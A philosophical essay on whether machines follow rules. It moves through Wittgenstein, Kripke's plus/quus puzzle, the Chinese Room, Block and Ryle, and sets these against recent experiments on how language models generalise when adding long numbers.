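In sections 193 and 194 Wittgenstein examines the idea that a machine somehow already contains its future movements. An engineer can work out from a drawing of a crank and a piston where the piston will be when the crank has turned halfway, and we are inclined to say that it *must* be there. But a real crank can bend, break or melt, so the "must" applies to the drawing, or to the machine when we use it like a drawing, as a symbol of how it moves.

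Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, traces the example to kinematics, the branch of engineering that treats machine parts as perfectly rigid, and especially to the work of Franz Reuleaux, which Wittgenstein knew. On Gandon's reading, Wittgenstein accepts this reasoning from engineers but objects to philosophers who suppose that every rule contains its applications in the way that an ideal machine contains its movements.

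According to its circuit diagram, a calculator shows 95 for 36 + 59, however old it is. But an actual calculator with a worn contact may show 85. We call 85 a mistake because we compare the device with the diagram, or with the arithmetic we bought it to do, and not because of anything in the worn contact itself.

### Did Wittgenstein and Turing disagree?

Shanker (1987), in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis*, reads Wittgenstein and Turing as opponents. On this reading, calculating is normative. Someone who calculates applies a rule that can justify or correct the result, whereas a mechanism only produces results. Turing's division of the clerk's work into tiny steps doesn't remove this difference, because a clerk who follows a very simple rule without thinking is still following a rule.

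One of Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures, which Turing attended, supports this distinction. Livengood and Sytsma report in *Empirical Investigations* that Wittgenstein described two uses of 25 × 25 = 625. Someone might use it to predict that 25 rows of 25 one-gram objects will weigh 625 grams, and weighing them could prove the prediction wrong. More often people use it as a rule and will not give it up whatever happens, so if a machine shows 624, they conclude that the machine is wrong.

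Shanker also attributes to Turing the view that his 1936 analysis entails that the mind is a mechanism. The analysis does not entail this, because it is about what a clerk can do by rote. Someone could accept all of it and still hold that minds do much more.

According to Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, Wittgenstein and Turing were learning from each other. Wittgenstein drafted his remarks on the machine as symbol after discussions with Turing and their friend Alister Watson in the summer of 1937. Floyd reads the remarks as a response that credits Turing for his paper and warns readers against misusing it. Turing's analysis began with the human clerk, so it involved human practice from the start, and Wittgenstein's phrase "humans who calculate" is a fair description of it rather than a complaint.

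The rest of that remark fits this reading well. Wittgenstein says that Turing's result could be expressed as games whose rules lead to a senseless instruction. Lupacchini explains this with a numbered list of rules, each of which generates a sequence of digits. A further rule takes its first digit from the first sequence, its second digit from the second sequence, and so on. If this rule is itself tenth on the list, then anyone following it must find its tenth digit by copying that same digit, which they haven't worked out yet. The instruction becomes "do what you are doing", which nobody can carry out. Turing used an argument of this kind to prove that no mechanical procedure can settle every question of logic. Wittgenstein's version is about whether someone can carry out an order, which suits Floyd's view that both men thought about rules in terms of people using them.

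Wittgenstein's biographer Ray Monk remains unconvinced and sees the 1939 lectures as an attack on Turing's whole way of thinking. Gandon points out that Wittgenstein was already comparing machines with rules in 1930, before he knew Turing, and that the machines in sections 193 and 194 are made of pins and sockets. This makes Turing a less likely source of the comparison, though it doesn't rule out Floyd's account of the 1937 draft. The dispute matters less than it seems for the question of whether machines follow rules, because Shanker and Floyd disagree about what Turing believed, and neither attributes to Wittgenstein the view that a mechanism follows a rule by itself.

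### 68 + 57

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When told that this is wrong, he answers that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Repeating the old examples won't help, because they fit both his understanding and ours.

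In 1982 Saul Kripke turned this into a famous puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it out with Kripke's numbers. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that you should have said 5, because by "+" you have always meant not plus but quus:

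*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All the sums you have ever done fit both addition and a rival rule that gives different answers for larger numbers. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 but asks what fact about you made "+" mean plus. You might answer that you meant the total you would get by counting two heaps together. But your past counting also fits "quounting", which gives a different result once a heap has 57 things in it. Your instructions for carrying digits can be reinterpreted in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes this as a challenge to the very idea that there are facts about what words mean.

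Kripke, as Gandon recounts, distinguished two meanings of "machine", a program and a physical object, in reply to the argument that a machine built to add would settle this question. According to that argument, the machine's structure would determine the answer to every sum, including 68 + 57.

A program is a set of symbols, so the sceptic can ask what fixes *their* meaning, much as Searle asked about the 0s and 1s in a circuit.

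A physical machine is also finite, whereas addition covers numbers of any size. A calculator with room for eight digits can't display 99,999,999 + 1, so it shows an error. Strictly, then, it computes a function that gives the sum when there is room for it and an error message otherwise, and this function is rather like quus. We prefer to say that the calculator adds and has run out of room.

A machine can also break, and what counts as breaking depends on what somebody meant it to do. Suppose a machine gives 85 for 36 + 59. It could be an adding machine that has stopped carrying, or it could be a cipher machine working correctly, since some ciphers require clerks to add each column and drop the carried 1. The two machines might be physically identical. Kripke concludes that we need the designer's intention to tell a fault from correct working, but the sceptic's question was about intentions.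 Wittgenstein had made the same point in the early 1930s, in a passage about a pianola that Raleigh quotes. Wittgenstein considers equating the meaning of the marks on the roll with the notes they produce. But a pianola in bad condition produces hisses and bangs, so we have to specify one in good condition, which assumes we already know which notes are right.

### What someone would have said

On the dispositional view, "+" meant plus because you would have said 125 if anyone had asked you for 68 + 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three difficulties for this view: dispositions are finite, they include dispositions to make mistakes, and they leave out what one ought to say. The second difficulty arises with a pupil who always forgets to carry, and so is disposed to answer 115. If her dispositions fix what she means by "+", then she means some other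 function and has computed it correctly, so nobody could ever make a systematic mistake. Kripke objected that the view is "simply an equation of performance and correctness".

The dispositional view does better with calculators than this suggests. Anyone can press the keys for 68 + 57 and see 125, and an engineer can open the case and see that no part checks whether a number has reached 57. The limit on size is also a less serious problem for a calculator than for a brain. No one knows what a person would say if she lived long enough to hear two numbers with a trillion digits. But if a circuit adds each column in the same way and passes the carry to the next, it is fairly clear how to build a longer one.

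So the view rules out that the calculator computes quus, and it gives a sensible account of how the calculator would continue. But it doesn't determine which of the calculator's outputs are mistakes, because the faulty adder and the cipher machine have the same dispositions. Some philosophers look for the missing standard in a mechanism's history, either in natural selection or in learning, while Kripke looked for it in the community.

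### What other people say

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a speaker considered alone makes "+" mean plus. We say that a child means plus once her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. Much in the *Investigations* fits this reading. A person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts. Nobody can obey a rule "privately", because then thinking one was obeying it would be the same as obeying it.

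The community has done only finitely many sums too. There are numbers that nobody has ever added, so everything anyone has ever said fits some version of quus with a high enough limit. Wright (1984) says that, as far as objective meaning goes, the community at large "ultimately fares no better" than the lone speaker. This seems right, because agreement explains how we tell a mistake from a correct answer in practice but doesn't supply the fact that the sceptic asked for.

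Kripke's problem is no worse for machines than for people. His sceptic began with a person, and brains, like calculators, are finite and can malfunction. Anyone who argues that a machine doesn't really add, because nothing in it distinguishes plus from quus, has to accept the same conclusion about people.

The communal answer may still exclude machines. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that in exchanges between people and language models, only the people enforce correctness and answer for what happens. On this view, someone who follows a rule in the full sense holds a position among others who can challenge them, sanction them and withdraw their authority to speak. Such a position is not a capability, so no test of behaviour could show that a model has one, however capable it became. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

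That view is coherent, but it makes rule-following depend more on status than Wittgenstein's examples do. In his example of teaching someone to continue a pattern, the teacher agrees, rejects and encourages, and the pupil responds. Training a network also involves correction, though usually by an automatic procedure. Raleigh takes Wittgenstein to require a broad, regular pattern in what someone says and does, within a practice where people accept correction. Raleigh also thinks Wittgenstein was open to an inorganic machine fitting that pattern. On this reading, a pocket calculator doesn't follow a rule, because people can repair it but not correct it. A language model comes closer if it withdraws a wrong sum when someone points out the missing carry.

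Floyd quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "I must have miscalculated" is the key to the foundations of mathematics. Someone who can say this and mean it does more than produce an answer, because she also judges it by a rule. This is probably the most useful difference to look for between following a rule and acting in accord with one, and it doesn't depend on what the calculator or the person is made of.

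### Sums longer than any in training

Kripke's puzzle has recently inspired experiments. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare the examples in a model's training to the sums that Kripke's speaker has already done. They further trained each of several existing language models on 50,000 additions, with numbers up to a chosen length. Then they tested each model on sums with numbers up to that length, one or two digits longer, and three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

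They also tried six remedies, three of them on addition. One gave the model each number's digits arranged in columns and had it produce the answer from the last digit backwards. Another kept the ordinary text but added numerical information to it, and trained the model to keep track of things like carries. A third, based on earlier work called Abacus, labelled digits by their column. These are some of the results:

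| Model | Longest numbers in training | Remedy | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | none | 30.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | columns | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | added information | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
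| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | added information | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column labels | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | added information | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

Without help, some models were nearly perfect on inputs within the trained length, though GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B were not. Accuracy collapsed for all of them just beyond that length. The remedies extended the length the models could handle but didn't remove the limit. The researchers tried the other three remedies on a different task, deciding whether every number in a list is positive. They stated the rule in the prompt, trained a model on written intermediate steps, and changed the way a model weighs the parts of its input. Accuracy still fell sharply once the lists were long enough.

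Barman and colleagues overstate the connection when they say that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. If Lucie-7B had added 34-digit numbers perfectly, Kripke's sceptic would have asked about longer ones. Its actual answers count as wrong only because we have already taken plus as the standard. The experiments are better evidence for a more ordinary conclusion, that these models apparently had not learned a method that works for numbers of any length.

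The researchers qualify even this. To add longer numbers, a model must also keep track of more digits. The column labels contain nothing about carrying, yet they raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on the longest sums from zero to 34.20%, so part of the trouble was in lining up the digits. But Llama-3.2-1B still failed on longer numbers, even though with the added information the last digit of the sum could be read from its internal states 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7%.

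### Right answers that do not come from the rule

Barman and colleagues tested separately whether ten models could form a general rule and whether they could apply it. One of their 214 pairs of word problems begins with Janet, who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

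Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the second problem directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%, but Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% through its formula and Qwen3-8B only 72.0%. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5% and Llama-3.1-70B to 2.3%. The failure at that size may have had little to do with forming rules. Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% when it solved the problem directly with the same quantities, so it probably just had trouble with the arithmetic.

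The ten models also answered 500 yes-or-no questions in geometry, each with the relevant rule stated in the prompt. OLMo-2-32B got 57.4% right, little better than chance, but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. Llama-3.1-70B got 80.0% right, with sound derivations for 69.0%.

In the most revealing test, five of the models were given a rule for adding column by column and had to apply it repeatedly. At each step the model had to add the last digits and any carry, write down the new digit, remove the last digits and start again with what was left. It had to record every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct record of the steps.

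In one case, Qwen3-32B was adding 55,900 and 40,560. It removed the digits correctly at each step but wrote 0 as every new digit of the answer, then added a step that the procedure didn't call for. Its recorded steps ended with a result of 100,000, but on the next line it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its own recorded steps.

This resembles Wittgenstein's example of the pupil with a table of letters. The pupil shows that he derives his copy from the table by consulting it, and someone who pointed at the wrong rows would not be deriving the copy from the table, even if it were perfect. Qwen3-32B was given the rule and gave the answer the rule requires, but it evidently got the answer in some other way. It acted in accord with the supplied rule but, in most of these cases, did not follow it. It may still have followed a different rule,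 if it had another method of adding.

### People also get long sums wrong

Most people would get some 35-digit sums wrong with pencil and paper, and we would call these mistakes slips rather than conclude that the people don't know how to add. If the comparison is fair, a model's failures on long sums don't show that it lacks the rule either.

If someone has the same small chance of a slip in each column, however, her accuracy should fall gradually as the numbers get longer. Without help, Lucie-7B got 98.60% of sums right with numbers of up to 30 digits. At a steady rate of slips, it should have stayed well above 90% at 34 digits, but it scored 2.29% on numbers of 33 and 34 digits. If a person added 30-digit numbers almost perfectly but nearly always failed at 34, her teacher might suspect that she had never learned the general method.

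Qwen3-32B's decline in the column-by-column test looks more human. Its accuracy fell from 90% with five digits to 39% with 35. With seven times as many digits, a constant rate of slips per digit would give about 0.9⁷, or 48%. Qwen3-32B did somewhat worse than a merely careless adder would, though its faulty records make it doubtful that its errors came from following the procedure carelessly. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero, while the same calculation would give 25%.

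People do long sums on paper, so it matters whether models may write out their working, but doing so helped less than one might expect. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 26% right when it answered at once, 14% when it worked step by step in its own way, and 39% when it had the supplied procedure. For the other models, the supplied procedure nearly always did worse than the better of the two alternatives. But the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, which lets them reason at length before answering, and capped the length of every model's responses. All ten models date from 2024 and 2025. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 add when they can work for as long as they like.

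How one responds to an error may matter more than how many errors one makes. A person whose working came to 100,000 would normally notice that something was wrong before writing 96,460 underneath, and would look for the mistake. Qwen3-32B wrote both numbers without correcting either.

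## Can a method be carried out if nothing in the process understands it?

A pocket calculator wouldn't detect a contradiction in its working, yet it almost never gets a sum wrong. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. In his 2012 essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he argues that this idea goes against a deep habit of thought. We send children to school because we expect competence to come from understanding, and for people that is nearly always the right way to get it.

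Dennett takes his title from a Victorian critic of Darwin, Robert Beverly MacKenzie, who complained that under Darwin's theory one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly but was wrong to find it absurd. He makes a similar point about Turing, who showed that a perfect computing machine needn't know what arithmetic is.

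Turing split a clerk's work into smaller and smaller steps until each required only a reaction to a symbol, something a machine can do. For example, a clerk who can't tell two long numbers apart at a glance can compare them one digit at a time.

Dennett exaggerates how new this was. He writes that before Turing, the people who worked as computers had to understand mathematics. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes instructions Turing wrote during the Second World War for such workers, who didn't need to know what the instructions were for. People could already calculate without knowing the purpose of the calculation. Turing added the idea that the individual steps didn't require understanding either.

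Replacing the clerk with a machine moves the understanding to the engineers who designed it, but the machine needs their understanding only to be built, not to operate. A calculator would go on adding if everyone who knew how it worked had died. Dennett also denies that a designer must always come first. Natural selection, which understands nothing, produced Turing, and Turing expected machines to learn. Trained networks fit this part of Dennett's case better than calculators do, because nobody wrote out the networks' method of adding.

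### "Sorta" understanding

Dennett says that a computer's central processor doesn't really understand addition but "sorta" understands it, meaning that it reliably adds when commanded to and puts the sum in the right place. A few levels up, the operating system sorta understands that it is correcting errors, and a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. At each level, a part does its job well enough for the next level to use it as a building block, whatever the part is made of. Dennett expects that parts built up in this way will eventually be so capable that what they do together deserves to count as comprehension. In a video talk, he says that comprehension is an effect of many competences, not a separate source of them.

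Dennett also thinks that no sharp line separates sorta understanding from real understanding. He says that a small child sorta understands her own sentence when she says "Daddy is a doctor", and that he himself sorta understands E = mc². This is plausible about the child, who knows some of what doctors do, but it is less clear that the processor belongs on the same scale. Searle had already granted in 1980 that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English well, French less well and German worse still. He also said that he understood no Chinese at all and that his adding machine understood nothing, which is consistent with understanding coming in degrees.

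### How the explanation avoids a regress

If a person understands a sum because a part of her brain reads the numerals and understands them, that part would need a smaller part to do its understanding, and so on without end. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a way to avoid this regress that Jerry Fodor, Dennett and Cummins had developed. It treats the mind as a little man in the head, or homunculus, who is made up of several stupider homunculi. Each of these is made up of others who are stupider still, until the last ones do completely mechanical work.

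Block's example is a machine that multiplies by repeated addition. To work out 6 × 3, it sets the answer to 0, then repeatedly adds 6 to the answer and takes 1 from the 3 until the 3 has become 0. Its parts have to add, subtract 1, set a number to 0 and check whether a number is 0, but none of them has to multiply.

The adding breaks down further. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, and two logic gates are enough to produce this. An "exclusive or" gate receives the two 1s and gives 0, which is the right-hand digit. An AND gate receives the same two 1s and gives 1, which is the left-hand digit, so the AND gate does the carrying. If someone then asks how an AND gate works, the answer is about switches and electromagnets. It mentions nobody who understands anything, so the regress stops there. (Searle's later objection, that voltages are 0s and 1s only for an interpreter, is a separate complaint about the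 same gates.)

Block also describes an AND gate made of a cat and three mice. The cat strains hard enough on its leash to lift a gate only when two of the mice are in view, and lifting the gate lets the third mouse reach some cheese. The cat presumably knows something about mice, but that knowledge doesn't help it understand the calculation, and an electromagnet would work just as well in its place.

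This explains how a machine can carry a 1 without anyone inside it who understands carrying. It doesn't show that a large enough collection of gates would understand anything.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's opposing argument, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), uses a person in place of Block's cat. Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could also answer such questions, using stored information about what happens in restaurants, and some researchers concluded that it understood the stories.

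Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another by shape alone, and for choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and they can't tell these from a native speaker's. According to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026), the thought experiment was new because it asked readers to imagine themselves inside the system, doing its work, whereas earlier ones had asked them to look at a strange system from outside.

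The man in the room understands every instruction, because the instructions are in English and concern shapes. He doesn't understand the story, or even know that there is a story or that anyone has asked him a question. So a person can understand every step of a procedure without understanding what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same feature in Turing's 1948 "paper machine" for chess, whose operator followed written instructions to produce moves and didn't need to know that chess existed.

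Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding Chinese, because he could run the program without understanding the language. An electronic computer has nothing relevant that he lacks, and unlike him, it doesn't understand the English rules.

Searle's example assumes that the man produces the right answers by following the steps. He therefore carries out a method for answering questions in Chinese without knowing that the steps answer questions. Searle disputes the further claim that whatever carries out such a method thereby understands the story.

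### If the man memorises the rules

Many critics gave what Searle calls the systems reply, which holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can.

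The last step is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's reply that parts of our brains may solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, although few of us could solve them ourselves. Something in a person can evidently do what the person can't. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, compared the man to a computer running an interpreter, which is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. The interpreter needn't have the abilities of the program it runs.

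David Cole and Block both suggest that the man with the memorised rules would be something like a case of multiple personality. Cole imagines a longer conversation than Schank's program could manage, in which someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers don't give Searle's height or breakfast, and nothing Searle believes or remembers affects them. On this view, if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody else with other memories and opinions, so Searle is the wrong person to ask. The same rules might even produce answers in Korean that showed a third set of memories and denied knowing any Chinese.

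Searle considered an early version of this reply, in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He objected that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if correct inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

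The comparison with the stomach is poor. Chinese speakers can read the man's answers as ordinary Chinese, whereas someone would have to invent a code to get sensible conversation out of digestion. But Searle is right that his critics haven't shown that a second subject exists. Cole argues only that if the program creates any understanding, it isn't the man's. His argument shows that the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing understands Chinese, but it gives no independent reason to believe that a Chinese speaker shares his head.

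### Cameras and water pipes

Other critics agreed with Searle about the room and tried to improve the machine. One proposal was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have some connection with actual hamburgers. Searle replies that some of the symbols the man receives might come from a camera, and some he hands out might move the robot's arms, without his knowing either fact. For the reason Copeland gives, the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether such connections could give a system's own states a meaning.

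Another proposal was to have the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the cells with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to a chart. The right answers come out, and Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand them. He thinks the simulation copies only the pattern of the brain's activity and leaves out its power to produce understanding. Cole tried to weaken this sort of intuition by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and would find it just as absurd that together they understood English.

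### Where Dennett and Searle agree

Dennett and Searle argued about this question in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Dennett accused Searle of denying that a whole can have abilities its parts lack. He wrote that a person enjoys a pizza, but we shouldn't look for a part of her that enjoys it.

Searle replied that he had never denied this. Water is liquid even though no single molecule of it is, and he thinks understanding is a feature of the brain in much the same way. Dennett describes the brain as trillions of moving parts, none of which understands anything. So both accept that the parts of a system can do their work correctly without understanding, and that a whole made of such parts can understand, because people do. They disagree about whether giving a system the right program could make it understand.

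Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes Searle's argument that programs are purely formal, so they deal with symbols only by shape, that form isn't enough for meaning, and that minds have meanings. Searle concludes that having a program is never enough for having a mind. Dennett points out that a program on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2, but a program running on a machine can do that and also run an oil refinery, because programming changes what the machine will do next in each situation. He thinks this kind of reorganisation is what could give something a mind.

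According to Dennett, Searle conceded in conversation that a programmed machine could in principle control everything a human body does. Dennett asked what extra power the brain could have if it made no difference to behaviour. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working quite differently inside. He is right that equal performance doesn't prove equal workings. But we can explain how a boiler differs from an electric motor, and Searle doesn't say what in the brain produces understanding. He regards that as a question for biology.

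Dennett's position is more cautious than Searle suggests. He thought it quite possible that no electronic computer would ever run the right program fast enough. A machine that went through the same steps a million times more slowly than another would take eleven and a half days to give a reply that takes the faster one a second, and it couldn't steer a body across a room. In 2012 he still thought that robots were getting closer to real understanding but had not reached it.

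### A machine that looks up every reply

Searle says very little about what is in the rule book, but its contents matter a good deal. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine with the simplest possible book. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of hour-long typed conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists all those in which the second speaker's remarks make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

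The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, whatever the judge typed. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant games against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, though he may know almost nothing about chess.

Block's machine is a stronger case than two methods that agree on the sums somebody has tried. It gives sensible replies to everything a judge *might* type within the hour, so no conversation of that length could expose it. It differs from an intelligent speaker only in how it produces the replies. Block objects only that looking up whole conversations is not an intelligent way to produce them. He does not require an intelligent thing to work as people do, and he says Martians whose minds worked quite differently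 could still be intelligent.

The machine does have a method, which is to look things up. It doesn't refute Dennett, who holds that some arrangements of parts that don't understand can produce understanding, not that all of them do. But it is a counterexample to any definition of understanding purely in terms of what a thing says, at least if a machine that couldn't be built can count against a definition. Block thinks it can. The list would be far too long to exist, but a definition is supposed to hold in imaginary cases too.

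### Adding numbers of up to 20 digits

For real machines, the size of the table matters. A table of sums for two numbers of up to 20 digits has 10²⁰ rows and 10²⁰ columns, or 10⁴⁰ entries. If each entry took up a single carbon atom, the table would weigh about 200 billion tonnes. Leaving out reversed pairs, such as 59 + 36 when 36 + 59 is already there, would only halve the weight.

A machine could store part of the table. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque estimated that the largest store anyone could build would hold about 10²⁰ numbers. The chance that a store of that size contains a randomly chosen 20-digit sum is about 1 in 10²⁰. So if a machine gets even a few such sums right without outside help, it is almost certainly taking the numbers apart and working on the pieces rather than recalling whole sums.

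This applies to trained networks too. Qwen3-0.6B got about three-quarters of its sums right on numbers of up to 20 digits, and it can't have memorised most of the longer sums. It could still have memorised smaller pieces, as people memorise 6 + 9.

Right answers to long sums therefore rule out one method but leave many others possible. For instance, Block describes two multipliers, one that works in decimal throughout and one that converts to binary and back.

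### The Summation Room

Levesque used the size of such tables against Searle. He imagined a room in which a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums. One book the man might use lists every possible answer. Levesque agreed that a man who used this book wouldn't be adding, but the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

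Another book, as short as a pamphlet, teaches a version of carrying that uses a small table of one-digit sums to add each column of twenty digits, working from right to left. The man needn't know that the table contains sums. Levesque claims that anyone who memorised this pamphlet would have learned to add, even if he had never heard of addition and the pamphlet used unfamiliar marks for the digits. Similarly, if Bob speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language, he speaks Alice's first language without knowing it.

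Levesque concludes that if nobody can fake long sums, nobody could fake an unlimited conversation in Chinese, so a man who memorised a workable rule book would understand Chinese. His claim about sums is convincing, but his conclusion about Chinese isn't. We say that the man with the pamphlet adds because adding can be done by following steps, and he follows them. Understanding Chinese includes knowing what the words mean, which the rule book doesn't teach, just as the pamphlet doesn't teach the man what its marks mean. If he had 36 chairs and fetched 59 more, he wouldn't realise that he could use the pamphlet to work out how many he had. Much like the man in Searle's room, he carries out his method correctly without knowing what it is for.

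## Can a system know how to do something without being able to state the method?

The man who memorised Levesque's pamphlet could have recited his steps, but he didn't know what they were for. Most cyclists know what riding a bicycle is for but couldn't say what they do to stay upright, and people still say that they know how to ride. Some philosophers think this know-how is an ability, in which case a machine might have it without being able to say anything about its method. Others think it consists in knowing facts about how to do the thing, in which case the machine would have to know some facts.

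### A regress of rules

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued against the idea that acting intelligently requires first considering a rule and then carrying it out. On this view, which he called the intellectualist legend, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before cooking from it. But a witty person can make good jokes and recognise bad ones without having a recipe for them, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules. An intellectualist could reply that people consult such rules too quickly to notice, but Ryle's main argument doesn't depend on what people notice.

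A person can consider a rule sensibly or stupidly. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning knows thousands of maxims that are useless to him at that moment, including cooking recipes, so he needs some sense to think of the right one. If acting sensibly always required considering a rule beforehand, he would first have to consider a rule for choosing maxims, and before that a rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end, so he could never act. Applying the maxim raises the same problem, because it is general and can't cover every detail of his situation. Ryle remarks that a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general merely by endorsing Clausewitz's strategic principles.

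Ryle's regress argument seems to assume that using knowledge means calling it to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports Carl Ginet's 1975 objection that someone leaving a room can turn the knob and push, using her knowledge that this opens the door, without putting it into words even silently. If knowledge of facts can guide people like this, the regress doesn't start. Some philosophers have tried to restart it by pointing out that people can use their knowledge well or badly even when they don't stop to think, so using it takes know-how too. But then using an ability would seem to take further know-how as well, which would be just as much of a problem for Ryle. The regress does refute the view that every skilled act begins with consulting a rule, but it leaves open whether skilled people know facts that they never need to consult.

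Computers fit this conclusion, since even Turing's rule-reading machine relies on a mechanism that works without consulting any rules. That doesn't make the mechanism intelligent, and Ryle had a reason for denying that it was.

### Drill and training

Ryle does not call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a well-drilled circus seal for performing its tricks flawlessly, because both meet a standard without applying it. An intelligent performer is ready to notice and correct lapses, to improve on successes, and to learn from other people's examples. A boy who answers a multiplication problem by rote while thinking about cricket may give the same right answer as a boy who is thinking about what he is doing, but only the second boy is working it out.

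A person can know how to play chess without being able to state the rules. A boy could learn by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they allow, without hearing or reading the rules. Ryle says the boy knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. A boy who can recite every rule but can't make the moves doesn't know how to play.

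*Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017) explains how Ryle thought people acquire such skills. Drill uses repetition to produce habits, where each performance copies the last. Training includes some drill, but it also uses criticism and example to stimulate the pupil's own judgement. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. She must also be able to answer questions in any order and use the tables, for instance to work out how many toes there are in a room with six people.

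Much of what engineers call "training" a network looks like drill. The training program repeats small adjustments over a great many examples. It gives no reasons, and at the start the network has no judgement for criticism to stimulate. But Ryle also distinguishes drill from training by what the pupil can do afterwards, and by that test networks come closer to training. A model that can add 20-digit numbers isn't just copying earlier answers. Ryle describes learning as becoming prepared for "variable calls within certain ranges". By that standard, a model has learned something even if it adds well only up to a certain number of digits.

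Networks are worse at noticing their own mistakes. During training, a separate program corrects them, and afterwards their settings usually stay fixed. A language model can still correct itself in the text it writes, but Qwen3-32B gave two different answers to the same sum, and its text didn't mention the discrepancy. So training a network starts as drill and can produce more than habit, but how close it comes to skill depends on the network. Children presumably start with a lot of drill too. A pocket calculator is in the same category as the clock, because it was never trained.

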